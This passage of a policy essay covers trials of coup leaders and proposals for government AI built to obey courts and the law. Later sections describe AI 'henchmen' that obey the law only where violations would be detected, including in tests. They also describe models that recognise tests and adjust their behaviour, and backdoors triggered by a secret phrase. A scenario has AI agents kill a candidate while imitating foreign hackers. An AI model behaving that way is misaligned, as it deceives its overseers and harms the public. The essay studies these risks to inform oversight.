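Kim Young-sam pardoned both men that December, after they had spent about two years in prison. The president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, whom a military court had sentenced to death in 1980, agreed to the pardon. Just before the 1996 verdict, Inter Press Service had quoted a commentator who expected a pardon whatever the court decided, because the generals still had strong support in their home provinces.

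### Other usurpers who came to trial

Greece tried its military rulers within about a year of their fall. The colonels who had seized power in 1967 lost it in July 1974, after backing a coup in Cyprus that led to a Turkish invasion. Parliament then declared that democracy had never lawfully ceased, which prevented the colonels from arguing that their successful coup had made their rule lawful. A court sentenced three of them to death in August 1975, and the government quickly commuted the sentences to life imprisonment.

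In Argentina, a civilian court tried nine commanders of the juntas that had ruled from 1976. In December 1985 it convicted five of them of crimes such as murder, torture and unlawful detention, but not of the coup. Peru's courts likewise imprisoned Alberto Fujimori mainly over killings by an army death squad. Prosecuting such crimes avoids the argument over revolutionary legality, because murder is a crime under both the old constitution and the new one. But this approach would not work against a usurper who used surveillance and automated force to take over without killing anyone.

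General Musharraf received a death sentence in December 2019 for suspending Pakistan's constitution in 2007. Prosecutors did not charge him over his much larger seizure of power in 1999, which the Supreme Court had upheld and parliament later validated. A lower court threw out the treason verdict in 2020. The Supreme Court restored it in January 2024, eleven months after Musharraf died in Dubai.

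| Leader | Seizure or attempt | First conviction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgios Papadopoulos, Greece | 1967, succeeded | 1975 | Death, commuted to life; died in custody in 1999 |
| Jorge Videla, Argentina | 1976, succeeded | 1985 | Life, pardoned in 1990; later returned to prison and died there in 2013 |
| Chun Doo-hwan, South Korea | 1979–80, succeeded | 1996 | Death, reduced to life; pardoned in 1997 |
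| Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan | 2007 emergency, lasted six weeks | 2019 | Death, in his absence; never served |
| Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil | 2022, failed | 2025 | 27 years and three months |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea | 2024, failed | 2026 | Seven years final; life and 30 years under appeal |

The two usurpers who failed were convicted within three years, while Papadopoulos, Videla and Chun were convicted after eight to seventeen years. The table also leaves out usurpers who never stood trial, such as Zia, who died in office, and Jorge Serrano of Guatemala, who fled to Panama in 1993.

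### Marriages, contracts and taxes under a fallen regime

Courts usually keep a fallen regime's ordinary acts in force, because people had no choice but to marry, trade and pay taxes under it. *Texas v. White* (1869) shows how a court can separate these acts from those that served the usurper. In 1865 the Confederate government of Texas sold US government bonds to George White and John Chiles in return for medicine and tools for preparing cotton. After the war, the state sued to get the bonds back. The US Supreme Court treated the rebel states' ordinary laws as generally valid, but it held that this sale was void because the rebels had made it to support the war. Texas could therefore recover the bonds.

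The Court treated private contracts similarly. In *Thorington v. Smith* (1869), it enforced a promise to pay for land in Confederate notes, at their real value in US dollars, because people in the area had used hardly any other money. In *Horn v. Lockhart* (1873), it made an executor repay the inheritance he had put into Confederate bonds on the heirs' behalf, because he had voluntarily lent to the rebellion.

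The Court had held in 1819 that a merchant who imported goods into a Maine town under British occupation did not owe American duties on them once the British left. The same reasoning would protect someone who paid tax to a usurper from having to pay it again.

In 1979, Bangladesh's parliament passed the Fifth Amendment, which ratified everything the country's military rulers had done during almost four years of martial law, beginning in August 1975, and barred courts from questioning it. The amendment blocked a claim by the owners of the Moon Cinema in Dhaka, which the government had taken as abandoned property. The High Court struck down the amendment in 2005, and the Appellate Division largely upheld that ruling in February 2010.

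The Appellate Division condoned measures that the lawful legislature could have passed, and measures needed for the ordinary running of the state or the welfare of the people. It took this list largely from Pakistan's *Asma Jilani* case. The phrase about welfare had helped General Zia in Pakistan, but it was less dangerous in Bangladesh in 2010 because the rulers whose acts it covered had long been out of power. Because a market now stood on the cinema's site, its owners were to be compensated, but they waited until 2018 for the order giving them nearly a billion taka.

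These rules also create risks for a usurper's suppliers. If a company sold him surveillance software, a later court might refuse to enforce the contract.

Courts would find it harder to separate a regime's ordinary acts from its political ones if an AI system had combined the two in the same decisions. Suppose the system granted business licences after weighing each applicant's safety record and loyalty. A court could not easily tell which decisions had depended on loyalty. It could let existing holders keep their licences, since customers and employees depend on those businesses, and order a new decision for everyone the system had refused.

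### How much a trial deters

A leader considering a seizure of power can estimate the punishment he should expect as

expected penalty = *p* × *q* × *S*

where *p* is the chance that he loses power, *q* is the chance of a conviction after that, and *S* is the sentence in years.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a usurper has an 8% chance of losing power in each of the next 20 years, that a fallen usurper has a 40% chance of conviction, and that the sentence is 30 years. Then

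*p* = 1 − 0.92^20 ≈ 0.81

expected penalty = 0.81 × 0.4 × 30 ≈ 9.7 years

Now suppose that automated force and surveillance cut the yearly risk to 0.5%. Then

*p* = 1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

expected penalty = 0.095 × 0.4 × 30 ≈ 1.1 years

Even if every fallen usurper were convicted, the expected penalty would rise only to about 2.9 years. Restoring it to the original 9.7 years through longer sentences alone would require a term of more than 250 years.

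The formula probably overstates the deterrent even without AI. Chun served two years of a life sentence, and his trial began more than 16 years after his coup. Few people planning a coup worry much about punishment 16 years later. Chun also could hardly have foreseen in 1979 the scandal that brought him to court.

In this formula, a failed attempt also counts as losing power, so a leader who doubts he will succeed has more to fear. The convictions of Bolsonaro and Yoon matter mainly to such leaders and to the officers they need, who have to consider their own chance of prison as well as their leader's.

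There is little historical evidence on how well trials deter coups, because no one can count the leaders who abandoned one for fear of prison. Argentina's army staged several revolts between 1987 and 1990, partly to stop the trials, but the country has had no coup since. South Korea convicted Chun, and Yoon still declared martial law 27 years later.

### Why fear of trial can keep a usurper in office

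A usurper already in power compares what happens if he leaves with what happens if he stays. In the example, stepping down means an expected penalty of *q* × *S*, or 12 years. Staying means *p* × *q* × *S*, so the extra penalty for leaving is

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *S*

This is about 2.3 years without AI and 10.9 years with it. AI that makes a usurper's rule more durable would therefore weaken the threat of punishment before the seizure and give him more reason to stay in power afterward. A longer sentence or a higher chance of conviction would increase both figures.

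Fear of prosecution may have led Yahya Jammeh to try to stay in power after he lost the Gambia's election of December 2016. He conceded defeat but changed his mind a week later, shortly after an opposition leader told a newspaper that Jammeh would be prosecuted. He may have had other reasons, and he eventually left when foreign troops entered the country. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric has found that since Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet was arrested in London in 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities have been much less likely than other leaders to go into exile.

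### Amnesties

An amnesty can persuade a usurper to leave by lowering his chance of conviction, but only if he believes his successors will respect it. Argentina's last junta granted itself an amnesty in September 1983, and the new Congress annulled it that December. After an army revolt in 1987, Congress stopped most trials of lower-ranking officers, and the president pardoned Videla and other commanders in 1990. The Supreme Court undid these measures in 2005 and 2007.

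A usurper who knows this history may want stronger protection than a statute provides. Pinochet remained head of the army for eight years after giving up the presidency. Fiji's military regime wrote its immunity into the constitution, and Pakistan's army chief obtained lifelong immunity in 2025 while still in command.

International law also limits amnesties. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Peru's amnesty for soldiers who had killed and tortured civilians had no legal effect. But the court's reasoning concerned grave human rights violations, so it did not stop states from granting amnesty to someone who had seized power without committing any.

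An amnesty that ends one seizure makes the next one less risky. A government could reduce this problem by offering amnesty only to subordinates who change sides early. The usurper would lose helpers while still facing the full penalty himself. The offer might have little effect on a usurper who had replaced most of his helpers with AI.

### *Trump v. United States*

In the United States, a president may escape punishment without an amnesty. In August 2023 federal prosecutors charged Donald Trump with conspiring to overturn the 2020 election. On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Trump v. United States*, that former presidents have considerable immunity from criminal charges.

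The Court divided a president's acts into three groups. He has absolute immunity when he uses powers that the Constitution gives him alone, such as the power to pardon. For other official acts, he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the authority and functions of the executive branch. He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

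The U.S. Supreme Court held that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials and left the trial judge to decide whether he was immune for most of his other acts. She never finished, because Trump won the 2024 election and prosecutors dropped the case under a policy against prosecuting a sitting president.

The Court also barred judges from asking about a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official. This would make a self-coup very hard to prosecute, because its leader often uses powers that would be lawful if used for another purpose. Yoon, for example, used a constitutional power to declare martial law and gave orders to generals he lawfully commanded, so the case against him depended largely on his motives.

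In dissent, Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson warned that a president might now order soldiers to kill a rival, or stage a coup, without facing punishment. The majority accused the dissenters of fearmongering with extreme hypotheticals. Ghiotto points out that the Court left later judges to decide case by case which acts are immune from prosecution, so nobody knows whether the dissenters are right.

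During the oral argument, Justice Samuel Alito suggested that a president who expects his opponents to prosecute him may refuse to leave after a close election. The same concern supports amnesties, and Jammeh's change of mind is some evidence for it. But an amnesty can require a leader to give up power first. The Court's immunity has no such condition, so it may also protect official acts that a president uses to stay in power.

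The immunity does not cover people who carry out a president's orders. Ghiotto stresses that an unlawful order remains unlawful even if the president cannot be prosecuted for giving it, so a soldier who obeys may still face trial unless the president pardons him. If AI systems carried out the order instead, prosecutors might be able to charge only the people who built or configured those systems.

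## Government AI built to obey the law and the courts

The threat of prison can't deter an AI system, so some legal scholars want developers to build AI that refuses illegal orders.

### What a law-following AI refuses

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal in *Law-Following AI*. They consider "AI agents" that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They want the law to require agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, to refuse illegal actions, no matter who orders them. These agents would still follow their users' lawful instructions.

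They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats the law only as a source of trouble for its user. A henchman may still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police. It breaks the law when the benefit to its user outweighs the risk. Henchmen are hard to detect because they behave like law-following agents wherever a violation would probably be discovered, including in most tests.

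In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI hacking agents to kill her opponent. The agents hijack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers. In Ghiotto's version of such an order, two commanders could refuse before it reached the SEALs. In the 2032 scenario, the order goes from the president through an AI adviser to the agents.

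O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law, and don't want them to obey literally every law. They would let an agent run some legal risk, because it is often unclear how a law applies. They leave the exact list of laws open. A list meant to stop a self-coup could be quite short, covering who may dissolve the legislature, who may use troops at home and when elections take place.

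AI agents might recognise an illegal order more easily than the soldiers Ghiotto describes, because an AI system can read an order's legal justification and the statutes behind it in seconds. GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time on one benchmark.

The law currently imposes duties only on people and organisations, so an AI system can't break it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this the easiest part of the plan. Spanish law, for example, already lets people sue an investment fund in its own name even though the fund is not a legal person.

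### A prison without a warden to sue

O'Keefe and colleagues think penalties after the fact are too weak for government AI, and an invented case shows why. A prisoner in a US state needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. The warden wants to punish him for insolence, so she forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and his eyesight is permanently damaged. He can't sue the state, which is immune, but he can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages for her.

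If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he would get nothing, because the statute allows suits only against a "person", the medical staff believed the note, and the state is still immune.

Congress could close this gap by letting victims sue the government directly, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, object more generally to officials treating lawbreaking as acceptable so long as they accept the penalty. The objection is even stronger for a usurper, who expects never to be penalized.

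They propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agency first shows, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The condition would cover surveillance, prosecution, policing and prisons, but probably not writing leaflets for national parks. Congress could also declare void any official act by an agent that had not passed the test, though judges would then depend on others to treat the act as void. They also suggest using chips that run only certified agents, which would avoid this problem.

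### Court orders, logs and shared control

The Institute for Law & AI asks, as a research question, whether engineers could design government AI to comply automatically with court orders and congressional subpoenas, but it offers no design. A supreme court could, for example, sign its orders with a cryptographic key, and every government system would check the signature and stop whatever the order forbade. The court would not need to send a marshal, as Chief Justice Taney did in 1861, when soldiers at Fort McHenry turned the marshal away.

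A foreign enemy who stole the key could then switch off the army. The court could split the key so that any five of nine judges had to sign. This would protect against one corrupt judge, but not against a president who arrested five judges and forced them to hand over their shares.

Forethought proposes that agencies log everything their AI does and treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance. The Institute for Law & AI suggests adding real-time reports to committees. These reports could expose a gradual accumulation of power without a leak, but they would be much less useful after a president had closed the legislature. They would also give more people access to more secrets. The Institute suggests that an AI auditor might check the government's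 systems without revealing what they are working on.

Forethought also suggests limiting how much automated force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise its use, and restricting where it works. A country could, for instance, build armed drones that operate in its capital only if the president and the speaker of the legislature both agree. Under that rule, South Korea's President Yoon would have needed permission to use such drones from the Speaker, who climbed a fence to vote against him. The drones wouldn't have to understand any law. But they might fail to operate during a foreign attack because nobody could reach the speaker.

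### The ten-unit example with units that obey the court

In the earlier example, a seizure of power fails if at least seven of ten army units refuse to take part, and a court ruling makes each human unit 80% likely to refuse. If three of the units are machines that always obey the usurper, the seizure fails 21% of the time. Now suppose the same three machines refuse once a court rules. They supply three of the seven refusals, so only four of the seven human units must refuse as well. The probability that the seizure fails is

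P(at least 4 refuse) = Σ (from k = 4 to 7) C(7, k) · 0.8^k · 0.2^(7 − k) ≈ 0.97

This is better than the 88% for an all-human army, but it assumes that the machines' legal constraint works. Three units that run the same model will share its flaws. If *q* is the chance that the constraint holds when it matters, the seizure fails with probability

*q* × 0.97 + (1 − *q*) × 0.21

With *q* = 0.8 this is about 82%, so the country would have been safer with soldiers. The machines are safer only if the constraint holds at least 88% of the time.

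Buying from several suppliers would help. If three companies each supplied one unit, and each constraint held 80% of the time independently of the others, the machines would be as reliable as the human units, and the seizure would again fail 88% of the time. But the constraints' failures would probably not be independent, because companies use similar training methods.

AI units that obey courts also make a captured court more dangerous. If such a court upholds the seizure before any other court can rule, the three AI units obey the usurper, and all seven human units must refuse to stop the seizure. If each human unit is only 30% likely to refuse, as it was before any ruling, the chance that all seven do is 0.3^7, or about one in 4,600. With an all-human army, the chance of stopping the seizure is about one in 100.

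### Which court, and which constitution?

The hardest problem for a system built to obey the courts is recognising the legitimate court during a seizure of power. Suppose a president closes the legislature and the supreme court declares the closure void. Later that day, he dismisses the judges and appoints new ones, who uphold it. The system now has contradictory rulings from two sets of judges, each issued in the supreme court's name.

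O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might settle unclear points of law by predicting what an appropriate court would decide. The agent couldn't count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. By the same logic, it shouldn't count on judges whom the president has just installed illegally. But to exclude them, it must first decide that their appointment was illegal, which is the kind of question it was supposed to settle by predicting a court's decision.

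The system could avoid judging legality by serving whichever government people actually obey. This bare efficacy rule would favour a usurper once he controlled enough of the state. Suppose a country has 100 government offices, 60 run by AI and 40 by people, and each AI office serves the government that more than half of all offices obey. A general stages a coup, and 10 of the human offices join him, leaving 90 against him. His technicians then reconfigure 41 of the AI offices, which gives him 51. The other 19 AI offices then switch to him automatically, bringing his total to 70.

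He might not need the 41 if he could feed the AI offices false evidence that most of the others had already switched. Pakistan's Supreme Court took twenty days to recognise the coup of 1958, but AI systems applying the same test could do it in minutes. The more offices AI runs, the less the test measures what people accept, because the systems are mostly checking whether other AI systems obey.

Developers could tie a government AI system to the constitution in force when the system entered service, including any later amendments that followed the proper procedure. It would obey only judges appointed under that constitution. In Fiji in 2009, such a system would have kept obeying the appeal judges after the president abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges.

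This rule also has drawbacks. In Nepal in 2025, a strict system would have refused to help Sushila Karki organise the election she had been appointed to oversee, because she had no seat in the House of Representatives. In Fiji, a system installed in 2005 would still reject the constitution of 2013 and every government elected under it. The Supreme Court's recognition of the new constitution would not change this, because the judges held office under that constitution.

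The rule would also do nothing about entrenchment by lawful means, such as the vote that abolished presidential term limits in El Salvador.

In Poland both sides appeal to the same constitution. An automated police unit controlling entry to the Constitutional Tribunal on 30 October 2026 would have had to decide whether judges must swear their oath before the president. For such disputes, developers could forbid the system to use force against any court or legislature with a plausible claim to be the lawful one. This rule would favour whoever already held the building, and a usurper might set up a rival court just to create a dispute.

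Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, give a reason to reject the efficacy rule. They think law is a good guide for AI mainly because, in a democracy, legitimate and publicly accountable institutions make it. A decree that people obey only because a general's drones enforce it lacks that justification. But an AI system that applied this reasoning would have to judge which institutions are legitimate. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to developers' own values partly because legal systems have settled ways to resolve disagreements, but a usurper attacks those procedures.

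The best compromise is probably to use different rules for force and for administration. Weapons and security systems should stay tied to the old constitution, because wrongly clearing a parliament building may decide who rules the country, while people can usually correct a wrongful refusal to clear it the next day. Systems that pay pensions or run hospitals could follow something like Lord Pearce's test and keep working under a usurper, as long as they did not directly help him hold power. Tax collection would be hard to classify, as it is under Lord Pearce's test.

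### Schake and Parsons on soldiers who refuse

Even if a system could tell which constitution applied, some people think armed servants of the state should not judge constitutional disputes at all. Several writers debated this about human soldiers in 2025. Graham Parsons, a philosopher at the US military academy at West Point, argued that an army can't be politically neutral if it obeys every order that isn't clearly illegal. He withdrew his essay that January, citing pressure from the academy, and Lawfare published it in May as *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient*.

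Kori Schake, a defence scholar, replied in Lawfare that an army can't function if every corporal or colonel judges whether the president's policy is appropriate. She also thought democracy would be in danger if soldiers held the balance of power among the elected civilians they serve. Another critic, Smith, also writing in Lawfare, cited Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of secular democracy and repeatedly staged coups.

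Parsons answered in Lawfare that refusing a clearly anti-democratic order differs from reviewing everything the government does, which he agreed is the courts' job.

AI that waits for a court's ruling largely meets Schake's objection, since judges would decide and the machines would obey. But courts are often too slow. No court had ruled on Yoon's martial law when the National Assembly voted to end it, and machines that followed orders until a judge ruled would have kept the legislators out. To help on the first night of a seizure of power, a system has to refuse some orders based on its own reading of the law.

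A government AI could judge for itself what is legal only where the law is very clear, and would leave unclear cases to a court. Parsons wants something similar from soldiers. In 2022, for example, Peru's army and police could see that President Castillo had no power to dissolve Congress, and an AI could have checked this too.

A machine's mistakes could still be worse than an officer's, because a model that misreads the constitution may affect every unit that uses the model, not just one officer's unit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own legal reasoning might reach very unorthodox conclusions and destabilise the legal order by acting on them.

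The US president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. A statute requiring government AI to refuse the president's interpretation might itself be unconstitutional. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would be valid, but they want to strengthen those arguments because the current Supreme Court has been receptive to broad claims of executive power.

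### What developers tell their models about illegitimate power

Some developers have already written rules of this kind. O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws and not to engage in illegal activity, but say it is unclear how well the models follow the law.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude that directly addresses seizures of power. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, quotes a passage under which Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check them,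 and whether they are acting openly.

These tests would catch some lawful entrenchment that a rule based only on the constitution would miss. But they leave much to the model's judgment, and a private company wrote them. Abiri objects that publishing such rules does not give them democratic authority.

Abiri also points out that the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri takes this to mean that the right to refuse does not apply in the army, where it matters most. Anthropic's statement was less definite, but it gave no assurance that military models would refuse to help with a coup.

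### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The department's terms would limit it to lawful uses, but the government's own lawyers would decide which uses were lawful, at least until a court disagreed, and a court would first have to learn what the government was doing.

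Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions. The government banned federal agencies from using Claude, and the Defense Department named the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used for firms linked to foreign adversaries. In March, Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., calling the measures unlawful.

On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. The court gave weight to the military's needs during the war with Iran.

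The suits concern the government's treatment of a supplier, and winning them would not require the Defense Department to buy AI that refuses illegal orders. Abiri concludes that limits on military AI should come from legislatures and treaties, not from the determination of one chief executive. A statute would at least bind every supplier, so the department couldn't avoid the limits by switching companies.

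### Retraining or replacing the system

A leader might still get around such a statute by changing the AI. He could have engineers retrain the system to obey him, or plant a backdoor that switches off its legal constraints when someone enters a secret phrase. Hernandez Delgado suggests requiring a regulator's approval before AI agents can operate, as Spanish law does for investment funds, and a new review whenever developers substantially retrain the agents.

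Such reviews work only if tests can show whether a system really follows the law. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which a system obeys the law under test and breaks it when unobserved. Experiments have found models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to pass it. A system might also follow the wording of the law while defeating its purpose, as many leaders do to entrench themselves. Respecting that purpose would require the kind of value judgment that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

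A president could also replace the system with one that obeys him, but this may take time, so he couldn't count on having it ready for a sudden coup. According to Abiri, the US military kept using Claude to process targets in Iran after the government banned it, because Claude was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly.

A president who wanted to use AI to seize power would first have to replace the government systems built to obey the law, while courts and legislators could still stop him. If a statute required law-following AI, replacing it with AI that would not follow the law would itself be illegal, and a judge could block the purchase or the retraining before any troops moved. But the judge would have to find out about it first, and the president could describe the new system as a routine upgrade and classify the details.
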